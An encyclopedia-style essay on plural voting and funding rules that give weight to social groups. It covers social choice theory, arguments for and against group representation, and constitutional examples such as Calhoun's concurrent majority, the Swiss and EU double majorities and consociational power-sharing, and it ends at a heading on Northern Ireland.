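# Plural collective decision-making: voting and funding rules that give weight to social groups

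## What it means for a decision to count groups

Plural collective decision-making is a family of voting and funding rules whose outcome depends on both how many people support an option and which social groups they belong to. Most familiar rules only add up support, so it makes no difference whether the winning side's voters come from every part of town or from a single congregation. Under a plural rule, support from several groups can beat a larger amount of support from one. Federal and power-sharing constitutions have long worked this way for states, languages and religions. Since the late 2010s, economists and programmers have written formulas that do something similar for online donations, ballots and public consultations.

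### Decision rules and anonymity

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into joint decisions, treats a *collective decision rule* as a function. In the simplest case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, n people choose between two options. Each person votes 1 for the first option or −1 for the second, and the complete list of votes is called a "profile". The rule assigns every possible profile a decision of 1, −1, or 0 for a tie. Majority rule and dictatorship, which copies the vote of one fixed person, both fit this description.

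Majority rule decides by *summed individual preferences*. With two options, each vote is a positive number for the first or a negative number for the second, and the sign of the total v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ determines which option wins. With more options, or with utilities that measure how much each person stands to gain, the rule adds up the votes or utilities for each option and picks the largest total. The utilitarian case for this is that when everyone has the same amount at stake, the majority's choice also maximises total utility. When stakes differ, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that a weighted majority does better, which still sums over individuals but weights each person in proportion to their stake.

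A rule is *anonymous* if swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of ballots, is anonymous, treats the options alike and responds to added support, so that one extra vote breaks a tie. Any other two-option rule lacks at least one of these properties. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) points out that the outcome under an anonymous rule depends only on how many voters choose each possible vote, and that these counts carry no information about who the voters are. A rule that uses group membership is therefore not anonymous.

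In one example, nine voters are numbered in order across three counties of three. Each county decides by majority, and a policy passes if most counties favour it. Voters 1 to 5 favour the policy and voters 6 to 9 oppose it. The first county is unanimously in favour, the second is in favour by two to one, and the third is unanimously against, so the policy passes. If voters 5 and 9 swap ballots, the total is still five to four in favour, but the second and third counties now oppose the policy by two to one, and it fails.

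A rule that counts groups can still be anonymous within each group. If voters 5 and 6, who live in the same county, swap ballots, the result doesn't change. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Symmetric majority rules*, divide a committee into subcommittees and call a rule anonymous with respect to them if rearranging ballots within a subcommittee never changes the result. Members of different subcommittees may then hold different amounts of power. For example, when a committee's president breaks ties, the president forms one subcommittee and everyone else forms the other. *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) describes a stricter arrangement that also treats subcommittees of the same size alike.

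A *plural rule* is a decision rule whose result depends on how support is spread across groups as well as on its total. To apply one, someone has to supply a *group structure*: a list of groups, who belongs to each, and how strongly. Who gets to draw up that list is itself a political question. The economist Glen Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, argues that assent from a range of social groups should count for more, even when every individual's degree of assent stays fixed. On this principle, breadth matters in itself, apart from any tendency of broad support to be larger. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, suggest asking of anything popular, "popular with whom?"

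A plural rule may sacrifice less equality than its loss of anonymity suggests. Bartholdi and colleagues propose a weaker standard, equity, which requires that for any two voters, some reshuffling of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place and leaves every possible result unchanged. The three-county rule meets this standard because whole counties can be exchanged, so every voter has the same role. But it cannot treat every *pair* of voters alike, since two people from one county are a different sort of pair from two people from different counties. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that, for almost all sizes of electorate, majority rule is the only rule that treats all pairs alike while also being neutral between the options and responsive to added support. A designer who wants agreement between strangers to count for more than agreement between neighbours therefore has to treat pairs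 unequally, but can sometimes still give every voter the same role.

Exchanging whole counties works only if the counties are the same size, and most real groups differ in size. Equal roles also do not prevent small coalitions from winning. In another example, each voter sits on one "row" committee and one "column" committee. If all the members of one row and one column vote the same way, their choice wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. This rule is also equitable, but with 100 voters in a ten-by-ten grid, 19 people can impose their choice on the other 81.

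Groups may also overlap, which weakens anonymity within groups further, because two people are then interchangeable only if all their memberships match. *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-inventor of quadratic funding, highlights the sociologist Georg Simmel's view that a modern individual is a unique intersection of many circles. A group structure that recorded all of those circles would leave no two people interchangeable, so anonymity within groups would guarantee nothing. Names would still be irrelevant in one sense, since two people could swap both their ballots and their memberships without changing the result.

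### A town with three groups

Suppose a town has 100 residents, each in exactly one of three groups. Group A has 60 members, group B has 30 and group C has 10. Residents vote by marking every proposal they approve.

All 60 members of group A approve proposal X, and nobody else does. In contrast, 31 people in A, 16 in B and 6 in C approve proposal Y. X wins on total approvals, 60 to 53, but Y has a majority in every group.

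Y's majorities are as narrow as possible. Suppose one resident of C who approves only Y swaps ballots with one resident of A who approves only X. The totals are still 60 and 53, but Y now has only 5 supporters out of 10 in C, so a rule that requires a majority in every group would reject it. A swap between two residents of C would have changed neither the totals nor Y's support in C.

### Three ways for a group to count

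A group can have its own votes or a veto. Its members first settle on a position, and the group then acts as a single voter. If each group in the town casts one vote by internal majority, Y gets three votes and X gets one. If each group has a veto, B and C both block X. The size of the majority within a group is lost, so A's approval of Y by 31 to 29 counts as much as its unanimous approval of X.

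A rule can also reduce the joint weight of a group's members because they tend to vote alike, without the group itself ever acting. This is a *correlation discount*. The rationale is that sixty people who usually agree provide less support than sixty people who judge separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each approval after the twentieth from any one group counts half. X then scores 20 + 40/2 = 40. Y scores 25.5 from A, 16 from B and 6 from C, for a total of 47.5, and wins. No group can block anything under this rule, and an option with a large enough lead in approvals from one group would still win.

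Finally, a rule can measure approval separately in each group and let each result raise the option's score. The simplest version averages the three approval rates, which gives X 33% (the average of 100%, 0% and 0%) and Y 55%. A group of ten then has as much influence on the score as a group of sixty, whether or not its members usually vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes a score of this general type for Polis, an online consultation tool. Polis estimates how likely a random member of each opinion group is to agree with a comment, and gives higher scores to comments that do well across the groups.

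All three approaches rank Y above X, but their rankings would differ if Y's six approvals in C came from A instead. Y's total would still be 53, but none of its approvals would come from C.

| Proposal | Total approvals | Groups with a majority in favour | Discounted total | Average group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 1 of 3 | 40 | 33% |
| Y | 53 | 3 of 3 | 47.5 | 55% |
| Y without C's support | 53 | 2 of 3 | 44.5 | 38% |

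If each group has a veto, the altered proposal fails. Under the discount, it loses three points, only because the six approvals have moved into a group that was already past its twentieth approval. The average falls by about seventeen percentage points but stays ahead of X. The difference between these results will matter a great deal to someone who worries about a small group being outvoted, while someone who worries that a large bloc is inflating its numbers may be content with the discount.

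### Similar names and neighbouring ideas

Proportional representation gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. It helps small groups win seats, but it needs no list of groups, and within a single constituency two voters can swap ballots without changing the seat count. If the town elected a ten-seat council and everyone voted along group lines, A would have six seats, B three and C one, and X would pass by six to four. The book *Plurality* (2024), by Weyl, Audrey Tang (Taiwan's former digital minister) and many contributors, uses the sign ⿻ for its central idea. Its chapter *⿻ Voting* observes that proportional systems often just postpone the conflict until the parties form a coalition. Weyl counts proportional representation among the pluralist features of European democracies because it pushes parties to share power. This is a fair description of its effects, though the seat formula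 is still anonymous.

Plurality voting, also known as first-past-the-post, is the rule that the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Despite the similar name, it is not a plural rule, because it adds up votes without giving weight to social groups.

John Stuart Mill's plural voting is the more instructive case because it does break anonymity, by giving some citizens extra votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill rejected wealth as a ground for these votes and held that only "individual mental superiority" could justify counting one person's opinion as more than one. Although the educated could be described as a group within which Mill's rule is anonymous, a graduate's double vote is worth two votes whoever else votes the same way. The rule adds up votes with fixed, unequal weights, so a proposal backed by both graduates and labourers gains nothing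 beyond the votes they bring. In a plural rule, by contrast, the effect of one more approval depends on where the other approvals came from. Breaking anonymity is therefore necessary for a plural rule but not sufficient.

A newer clash of names arises because RadicalxChange, a non-profit that promotes many of these ideas, calls quadratic voting "Plural Voting". In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and one vote on an issue uses 1 credit, two votes use 4 and three use 9. The basic rule, as described in RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting*, measures how strongly individuals feel and ignores groups. It becomes a plural rule only with an addition, such as the digital membership markers that the organisation suggests for detecting support across groups.

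### Where the idea comes from

Rules that count groups have several origins. Federal constitutions gave states a weight of their own, as in the US Senate, and power-sharing (or "consociational") constitutions did the same for language communities in Belgium and religious communities in Lebanon. In 1946 the statistician Lionel Penrose proposed that a country's voting weight in the UN General Assembly should grow with the square root of its population, the rule from which *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* starts. Penrose wanted equal power for individual citizens rather than broad agreement, but his argument depended on the difference between people who vote independently and people who vote as a bloc. Quadratic voting, which Weyl developed with Steven Lalley, and quadratic funding, from Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Weyl, applied square roots to individuals' votes and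 donations, and in their original form took no account of groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes how the assumption of isolated, selfish individuals caused trouble at the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, and how a formula that takes social connections into account replaced the original in most of its funding rounds. By then Weyl, Tang and others were calling the wider programme "plurality", with the motto of cooperation across difference. *What is ⿻?*, in the book *Plurality*, defines it as "technology for collaboration across social difference". The book's voting chapter traces much the same history, from federal chambers through Penrose to quadratic voting and correlation discounts, though it was people working on the later rules who connected these steps in retrospect. The chapter describes the constitutional versions as mostly haphazard and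 rigid, tied to old divisions that may no longer be the ones that matter.

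## Arguments for giving groups weight

Under a plural rule, a proposal can lose to one with fewer supporters because too many of its own supporters come from one group. Defenders of the rule owe the losing side a reason. The main reasons in political philosophy start from minorities that lose every vote, the knowledge people gain through their position in society, and the role groups play in forming a person.

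### Minorities that always lose

Lani Guinier's *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a 1994 talk on her book of the same name, describes a lawsuit she worked on as a civil rights lawyer in Phillips County, Arkansas. Black residents made up 53% of the county's population but 44% of its electorate, and in some precincts not one white person voted for any black candidate. Countywide office required a majority, with a run-off two weeks later if no candidate won one. White voters could therefore split their votes among several candidates in the first round and unite behind one in the run-off. No black candidate had won countywide office there in the twentieth century. Sam Whitfield, who was black, testified that he led the first round of one election with about 44% of the vote. He said the white candidate in third place called him the best qualified person running, but told him that a white farmer married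 to a schoolteacher could not support him publicly and stay in the county.

The argument that Guinier built on such places has three premises:

1. Political equality requires a fair chance of getting some of what one votes for, as well as a vote of equal weight.
2. Where a larger bloc votes together on every question, members of the smaller bloc have no such chance.
3. Giving the smaller bloc some power of its own would restore that chance at an acceptable cost.

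Guinier takes the idea of a fair chance from James Madison. On her reading, majority rule is fair as long as members of today's majority might defect tomorrow, because people who could soon be in the minority have reason to treat the losers well. In a shorter essay, *Tests of Political Fairness*, she calls this condition reciprocity. Her alternative to winner-take-all rule is "taking turns", a phrase she got from a conversation with her four-year-old son. They were discussing a magazine picture of six children, four of whom had voted to play tag and two to play hide-and-seek, and he decided that the children would play tag first and then hide-and-seek. In *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy*, a 1995 review of the book, Richard Briffault takes the principle to mean that a minority's share of turns should roughly match its share of the population. The two children who voted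 for hide-and-seek would then choose one game in three.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein denies that losing every time is unjust in itself. In his New Republic review of *The Tyranny of the Majority*, he points out that many groups never elect one of their own, including optometrists, Volvo drivers and Republicans in Chicago. Nobody worries about them, because candidates still compete for their votes, and a small group that could swing an election may do very well. Losing groups also get concessions. And everyone belongs to many groups, so a person who always loses as a smoker may often win as a Catholic or a stockholder.

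Sunstein's reply narrows Guinier's claim more than it refutes it. He accepts that black Americans might have a special complaint if prejudice shut them out of coalitions, if their interests directly opposed those of white Americans, or if voters of each race refused to support candidates of the other. He doubts that these conditions held across the country in the early 1990s, because some white candidates worked hard for black votes and black candidates often worked hard for white votes. But in Phillips County, the third-placed candidate agreed with Whitfield and didn't dare say so, which is direct evidence that a coalition was blocked. Optometrists face no similar obstacle.

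It is hard to say exactly what a permanent minority lacks. Arash Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), argues that its members lack power. He holds that people gain power when others tend to want the same things they do, even if they have no influence over those others, and that equality therefore sometimes requires institutions, such as federalism, that depart from majority rule. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test this claim on an electorate in which 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. If any one voter switched sides, white supremacy would still pass, so it is hard to see how a single white voter has more power than a single black voter.

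A defender of Abizadeh's view could say that if a white voter opposed white supremacy, it would be because social conditions had changed, so other white voters would have changed their minds too and he would still be on the winning side. Ingham and Kolodny answer that power depends on what people could do given the past as it actually was. For example, a man who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when it is forecast has no power over the weather, even though rain usually follows his prayers and, if he had not prayed, it would have been because the forecast was dry.

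In another constructed case, a member of a minority has more power than a member of the majority. Voter 1 usually votes alone against voters 2 to 5, but with probability p, voters 2 and 3 join voter 1 and the three win. Abizadeh's proposed measure gives a vote a score of 1 if it is one of three winning votes, 3/4 if one of four, 3/5 if one of five, and 0 if it loses. Suppose p is 0.2 and voter 1 favours the proposal.

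| Action | Expected score for voter 1 | Expected score for voter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the proposal | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Vote against it | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Voter 1 loses four times out of five, but either of voter 1's actions achieves more in expectation than the same action by voter 5. The result holds whenever p is between 3/23 and 1/2.

If individual power is not the problem, the complaint must rest on something else. Ingham and Kolodny list three candidates and leave the choice open: the minority's preferences go unsatisfied, the policies that result oppress it, or the larger group holds all the power as a group. If the problem is oppressive policies, the first remedy is rights that no vote can override. If it is unsatisfied preferences, an outnumbered libertarian or Bolshevik has the same claim as a racial minority, which both Abizadeh and his critics regard as absurd. Unequal power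 between groups is the most direct reason for group weights, but only if the distribution of power between groups matters in itself. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that it may in societies with a history of group-based injustice.

Blocs that lose on every question may also be less common than the argument implies. Nenad Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, replies to Abizadeh that every community contains many sub-identities, so if citizens vote often enough on single issues, nobody will always be in the minority. This is more convincing for a country with varied political questions than for a county where race decides every contest. Phillips County is also an awkward example because most of its residents were black. Officials moved polling places in black neighbourhoods about eleven times in two years, and 40% of black residents had no access to a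 car, truck or van, compared with 10% of white residents. Easier access to the polls might have changed who was in the minority among voters, without a new way of counting votes. Guinier said that her remedies might have no application outside places like Phillips County.

Those remedies started with cumulative voting, which lets people give several votes to one candidate and needs no list of groups. For legislatures that still shut out minority members, she more tentatively proposed supermajority rules or a minority veto on critical minority issues. Briffault shows that these two rules, which she treated as equivalent, can have different effects. On a council with five white and four black members, a two-thirds rule means the white members need one black vote to pass a measure. If a measure instead requires the consent of most black members, two of them can block it even when the other seven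 members support it.

Briffault's main objection is that Guinier's principle concerns results, although she presents it as a matter of fair procedure. She wrote that each protected group has a right to have its interests satisfied "a fair proportion of the time". To enforce this, a court would have to decide which bills mattered to the minority, how much each one counted, and whether a compromise was a victory or a defeat. Pamela Karlan, a former colleague who had campaigned for Guinier's nomination to the Justice Department, finds the same problem in *Democracy and Dis-Appointment* (1995). If white representatives listen to their black colleagues, debate their proposals seriously, disagree, and vote them down, Guinier cannot say whether this is unfair without a view about how often minorities should win.

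A veto is also poorly suited to the grievances that most concerned Guinier. Briffault observes that she complained less about majorities taking things from black citizens than about majorities failing to spend on urgent needs. A veto lets a group block a hostile law but not pass a budget. Karlan adds that a supermajority rule may let a conservative minority block a progressive coalition of black and white members.

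### Knowledge that comes from social position

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young defended group representation even for groups that sometimes win. Her argument, which she developed in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) and *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), can be put in four steps:

1. People in different social positions have different experiences, and therefore know different things about how their society works.
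2. If nobody from some position takes part in a decision, the participants will probably overlook what people there know, and will mistake their own outlook for a neutral one.
3. Outsiders cannot reliably fill the gap.
4. Guaranteeing the missing group a part in the decision is worth the cost.

The decision is worse because the participants lack relevant facts, and less fair because some people have to live under terms that others set. In the 1990 book, Young proposed public support to help disadvantaged groups organise, a duty on officials to show that they had considered the groups' proposals, and a veto for groups over policies that directly affect them. Her examples of the veto were reproductive policy for women and land use on reservations for Native Americans. She offered these measures only to oppressed groups because, she argued, privileged groups already get a hearing. Weyl counts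 Young among the thinkers closest to him but disagrees with her on this restriction. He wants broadly acceptable formulas for deciding which divisions deserve emphasis, whether the groups involved were historically marginalised or protected.

The standard objection is that giving groups weight is *essentialist*, meaning that it assumes members of a group share some essence and so think alike. Women disagree about abortion, and a woman on a committee may hold the same opinion as every man on it. Sunstein makes a similar point against Guinier, noting that black Americans disagreed among themselves about crime, welfare and reproductive policy. Young answered the essentialism objection in *Inclusion and Democracy* by separating three things a representative might represent. An *interest* is something that affects a person's prospects. An *opinion* is a judgement about what should be done. A *perspective*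 is the experience and social knowledge from which a person starts thinking, and it doesn't determine what they conclude.

Suppose a town is redesigning its railway station. Residents who use wheelchairs know that the lift breaks down on wet days and that staff lock the side entrance at six. That knowledge is part of their perspective. Most of them have an interest in reaching the platform, though those who never travel by train may not. Their opinions may differ, with some wanting a second lift and others a taxi subsidy. A planning committee without wheelchair users may never ask about the side entrance. The committee can include a wheelchair user without assuming which plan that person will favour.

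Young's distinction between perspective and opinion is a good answer to the charge of essentialism, but it weakens the case for counting votes by group. If a perspective does not determine an opinion, the number of wheelchair users who approve a plan is a poor measure of how much of their knowledge went into it. The distinction supports giving groups a place in the discussion, but giving them weight in the final tally requires a further argument. It also presupposes that the group has a shared social position. *Majoritarianism Without Majorities* (2024) argues that ethnic majorities are often only census labels for a collection of minorities. A rule that assigned one perspective to such a category would hide the differences that Young wanted a public to hear.

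The political scientist Jane Mansbridge tried to say when the costs are worth paying. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), she considered representatives who share the background of the people they represent, and found four circumstances that favour them:

- Mistrust makes it hard for the group to communicate with outsiders.
- The group's interests on an issue have not yet taken a clear shape, so voters cannot tell a representative in advance what to do.
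- A history of exclusion has led people to doubt that members of the group are fit to govern.
- Past discrimination has made the group doubt the government's legitimacy.

She weighed these benefits against the risks of encouraging essentialism and of voters excusing poor work by someone who resembles them. Because the circumstances change, she preferred flexible arrangements to permanent quotas.

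Mansbridge also distinguished between discussing a question and settling a conflict of interests by vote. In principle, one person may be enough to bring a group's perspective into a discussion, but in practice several are better, because members of a group hold a range of views and a lone member is easy to ignore. When a vote settles a real conflict of interests, each side should have power in proportion to its numbers. On this account, the value of a small group's perspective can justify giving it more than a proportional role in discussion, but not more than a proportional share of the vote.

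Even when a group has representatives, their colleagues can also easily deprive them of influence. Karlan recounts several of Guinier's examples. White legislators in Louisiana drew the state's congressional districts at a secret meeting without their black colleagues. A Texas school board changed its procedures after its first Mexican American member won a seat, which made it harder for her to put items on the agenda. When an Alabama county elected its first black commissioner, the incumbents took away each commissioner's control of road crews and gave a white commissioner charge of the road shop in his district. Such cases are the best reason to want formal power as well as a voice, but they support it as a remedy for exclusion rather than as a way to use any special knowledge the newcomers had.

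People outside a group may also be able to speak for it. Guinier held that white candidates can legitimately represent nonwhite voters if those voters elected them, because she cared about who chose the representative. She still thought that some representatives from the group itself might be necessary. Evidence that varied groups make better decisions is suggestive at most. Weyl cites studies in which scientific innovation tends to come from connecting fields that had not been in contact, and reviews that find benefits from diverse teams. This research concerns people who work together, which is very different from adding up ballots that strangers cast alone.

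### Groups as part of the person

The most ambitious case for group weight begins with what a person is:

1. People get many of their aims, loyalties and abilities from the groups they belong to.
2. A rule that treats them as separate individuals therefore misses something of value.
3. Giving weight to groups would take account of it without subordinating their members.

It is hard to deny that groups matter to people's lives, but theorists disagree about what follows. The sociologist Georg Simmel argued that people become more individual as they belong to more intersecting social circles. The British pluralists of the early twentieth century focused more on the groups themselves. John Neville Figgis, an Anglican priest and historian, argued that a church has a life of its own and does not need the state's permission to exist. The socialist G. D. H. Cole denied that anyone can represent another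 person as a whole. He thought representatives can stand only for particular purposes, such as people's work or what they buy, so people should vote separately in the body that serves each purpose. Harold Laski described the state as one association among many, which has to compete with churches and trade unions for loyalty. Yet in *A Grammar of Politics* (1925), he kept a parliament of territorial representatives and gave organised interests a right to be consulted. His position shows that one can think groups are vital to people's lives without giving them votes.

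Weyl goes further than Laski. He writes that groups are "not mere vehicles for individual interests" and that institutions should give them a standing beyond the sum of their members. He wants groups to answer to their members, but he doesn't consider the members fundamentally more important than the groups.

Individualists think it is a moral mistake to give weight to groups themselves, because only people can be happy or miserable, free or oppressed. A language shapes everyone who speaks it, but that doesn't mean it should have a vote. If a group dissolved and every former member were better off, it is hard to say who would have been wronged.

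A defender of group weights can accept that only persons matter and justify the weights by what they do for persons. Similarly, the law treats a company as a single party to a contract because this is useful to people, which doesn't imply that companies have feelings. Weyl's case for rewarding agreement across groups is largely of this kind. He discusses seven kinds of model, including one in which people from the same group tend to make the same errors. In another, an outsider decides how far to trust a coalition. If all its members are connected to the outsider through one acquaintance, adding members adds no trust, whereas a coalition with several independent connections can gain more trust. A third concerns factions that might capture several institutions at once. Someone who believed that only persons matter could accept all of these models. A plural rule is easier to defend without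 the claim that groups matter in themselves, which adds little to the models.

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, gave the best-known individualist defence of group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argued that people need a secure culture because it supplies the options from which they choose how to live. He distinguished two kinds of demands that groups make. *External protections* shield a group from decisions by the larger society, as when an indigenous people has special control over its land. *Internal restrictions* let a group limit its members' freedom to question or abandon its customs. Kymlicka accepted external protections when they make groups more equal, and rejected internal restrictions.

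The political theorist Brian Barry attacked this approach in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He held that justice requires the same legal rights for every citizen and a fair distribution of resources and opportunities. He thought special rights for cultural groups divide poor people who could otherwise act together, and may strengthen leaders who treat their own members badly. Closing the gap between two groups' average incomes can also leave the gap between rich and poor as wide as before. Sunstein had made a related argument against Guinier, suggesting that voting rules would seem much less urgent if the difference in poverty rates between black and white Americans narrowed. Nearly a third of black Americans were then living below the poverty line, compared with about a tenth of white Americans. He also recognized the reply that ordinary politics may never narrow this difference while the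 people affected keep losing.

In a 1979 essay that Briffault quotes, Barry wrote that majority rule becomes more harmful to a minority's interests the closer a society comes to having a solid majority and a minority that always loses. His egalitarian objection therefore applies most strongly to rights meant to preserve a culture, and much less to power that protects people from a hostile bloc.

### Dissenters inside a protected group

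Kymlicka's distinction between protecting a group from outsiders and letting it restrict its own members is hard to apply when a single power does both. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man. The tribe's rules denied membership to her children, although they admitted the children of men who married outsiders. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she could not sue the tribe in federal court over the rule. The tribe's immunity protected its self-government from outside interference, but it also meant that Martinez could seek a remedy only from the body that had made the rule.

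Figgis's favourite example raises the same difficulty, that recognising a group tends to mean recognising whoever controls it. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland joined another church, but a small minority refused. In 1904 the House of Lords awarded the Free Church's property to the minority because they had kept to its original doctrines. Figgis thought the judges had treated a living body as if it were a dead founder's trust. But if the church was a person with a will of its own, somebody had to say what it willed, and in practice that was the majority.

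A group veto lets a majority within a group block a law that would protect the group's other members. In the town with three groups, six of group C's ten members could block a law that protects the other four from their own leaders. Separate votes for each group also hide dissent, because a group's outvoted members have no further effect on the result. If the rule instead averages approval rates across groups, dissenters keep their influence, and those in small groups gain influence. One person in C moves the average by about 3.3 percentage points, six times as much as one person in A.

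This extra influence creates a risk of tokenism. David Schraub, in *Distinctive Political Status of Dissident Minorities*, defines a dissident minority as people who disagree with most of their own minority group about something the group considers central to its equality. He writes that most Jews are pro-choice and most are Zionist, but that only anti-Zionist Jews are dissidents in this sense. He argues that any deliberation that guides or legitimates collective action is obliged to follow an "anti-tokenization principle". Rules that reward breadth can encourage tokenism. If any support from C earned a bonus, the backers of a proposal that most of C hated would only need to find one resident who liked it. A rule based on the approval rate within C is harder to game, because that resident changes the rate by only ten points.

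### Which ways of counting the arguments support

Suppose all 60 members of A back one proposal in the town, while all 40 members of B and C back a rival.

| Way of counting | A's proposal | B and C's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 60 | 40 |
| One vote per group | 1 | 2 |
| Approvals after the twentieth in a group count half | 40 | 35 |
| Average group approval | 33% | 67% |

The argument from permanent minorities supports giving a group its own votes or a veto. A correlation discount does not help here, because group A still wins. Averaging helps B and C while they vote together, but if A and B unite against C, C loses under every method in the table. Only a veto or a guaranteed turn protects a small group that has no allies. The case for either is good when the group cannot find allies, and weakens as coalitions become possible.

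Young's argument fits with measuring approval separately in each group, which does not require assuming that a group's members agree. A low rate in C shows everyone that people there may know something relevant. This is a better reason to reopen the discussion than to give ten people the same influence on the result as sixty. Giving each group a single vote would hide the differences of opinion within groups that Young was careful to allow for. Discounting the votes of members who agree would require assuming that they are merely repeating one another, which needs a separate argument about correlated errors.

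Figgis's and Cole's versions of the argument from the formation of persons favour giving a group its own vote, at least on matters within its purpose. Simmel's version, in which people belong to overlapping circles, fits a discount better, because people can share some of their ties without forming a bloc, and a formula can reduce their joint weight by degrees. None of these versions supports averaging, because groups' role in forming their members is no reason to give a group of ten the same weight as a group of sixty.

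## Constitutions that give named groups votes or vetoes

Under a *concurrent majority*, a proposal passes only if every listed group consents to it, usually by a majority of the group's own members. A *double majority* requires only a majority of all voters and a majority of units, such as states or provinces, so a proposal can pass even if one unit objects.

In the town with three groups, proposal X fails under both rules and Y passes under both. The rules give different results for the altered version of Y, in which C's six approvals come from A instead. It passes under a double majority because it has 53 approvals and majorities in A and B, but C can veto it under a concurrent majority. Since C has only ten members, five of them can block a proposal that the other 95 residents want.

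### Calhoun's veto

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and US vice-president, developed the theory of the concurrent majority in two treatises published after his death in 1850. He argued in *Discourse On The Constitution and Government* that each interest in a community should have a "negative", or veto. Otherwise, he thought, whoever controlled the numerical majority could tax and legislate at everyone else's expense. He also predicted that the veto would spread "kind feelings", as each side competed to promote the others' interests (quoted in Rice 1991, *John C. Calhoun*).

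Calhoun devised this theory to defend the slaveholding states, which were a minority in the Union. The Bill of Rights Institute notes in *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* that his political thought consistently served their cause. Enslaved people made up about 58% of South Carolina's population in 1850, but they had no vote, and Calhoun did not count them among the interests that needed a veto. His rule would therefore have let a minority of the state's inhabitants stop the rest of the country from interfering with their power over the enslaved majority.

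Group vetoes can protect a persecuted people as well as its persecutors, so this history does not refute them. Calhoun's use of the veto violated his own criterion, which required the consent of every portion of the community that might be "unequally and injuriously affected by the action of the government". Nobody fitted that description better than enslaved people, whom the law treated as property. A veto preserves existing arrangements whether or not they are just, and it protects only the groups it is given to. Anyone who proposes one needs to defend both the choice of groups and the status quo.

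### Voters and territories in Switzerland and the European Union

Switzerland requires a double majority to change its constitution. Under Article 142 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation*, which Mexico's Electoral Tribunal reproduces in English, a proposed change needs a majority of those who vote and a majority of the cantons, the country's states. The popular vote in each canton decides that canton's vote. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote each, for a total of 23, so a proposal needs at least 12 canton votes.

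The popular and cantonal votes diverged on 29 November 2020, over an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for harm to people and the environment abroad. It won 50.7% of the popular vote but only 8.5 of the 12 cantonal votes it needed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Switzerland responsible business initiative narrowly rejected despite gaining 50.7% of popular vote*. *Swiss votations on November 29, 2020* describes it as only the second popular initiative in more than 125 years to win the popular vote but fail in the cantons.

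The cantonal count protects small cantons, which are not necessarily the country's most vulnerable minorities. Uri has about 37,000 inhabitants and Zurich more than 1.5 million, yet each has one vote. The rule did not help linguistic minorities in the 2020 vote. French-speaking Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura all supported the initiative, as did Italian-speaking Ticino. Most of the cantons that defeated it speak German, the country's majority language.

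The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, counts both states and population. The Council's *Qualified majority* explains that about 80% of EU legislation passes by this method. A proposal normally needs the votes of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign-policy chief, it needs at least 72% of the states, currently 20, and the population threshold stays the same.

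The population threshold applies only if at least four states oppose a proposal, which limits the power of the largest members. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so they could otherwise block any law by themselves. Any 13 members can also block a proposal, even the 13 smallest, which have only about a tenth of the population. No single state has a veto under this procedure, so it is much closer to Switzerland's rule than to Calhoun's. Critics have long proposed weighting votes by the square root of each state's population instead.

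### Power-sharing between communities

Territorial rules need no decision about a person's identity, since everyone lives somewhere. But in a country where rival communities live side by side, territory may be a poor guide to who needs protection. Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-American political scientist, used the term *consociational democracy* for systems in which the leaders of such communities govern together. His first model was the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants and secular groups once had their own parties, schools and newspapers. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he identified four features:

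- **Grand coalition:** leaders of all the significant communities share executive power.
- **Mutual veto:** each community can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.
- **Proportionality:** communities receive seats, public jobs and public money roughly in line with their size.
- **Segmental autonomy:** each community runs its own affairs, such as its schools.

Lijphart acknowledged that the mutual veto was Calhoun's concurrent majority and that it could lead to deadlock. He gave three reasons to expect communities to use it sparingly: overuse would invite retaliation, simply having a veto might make them feel secure enough not to use it, and leaders could see that deadlock would hurt everyone.

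These reasons did not hold in Cyprus. Its 1960 constitution required tax laws to win separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. There were 35 Greek Cypriot members and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, so eight of the 50 could block a tax law. The Turkish Cypriot members did so in 1961, during a dispute over other parts of the constitution, and by the end of 1963 the two communities were fighting. Lijphart counted Cyprus as a failure of power-sharing and partly blamed the imbalance in numbers, with about four Greek Cypriots to every Turkish Cypriot. If he was right, a mutual veto is least reliable when a small minority faces a large majority, even though such a minority has the most reason to want one.

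### Cross-community consent in Northern Ireland

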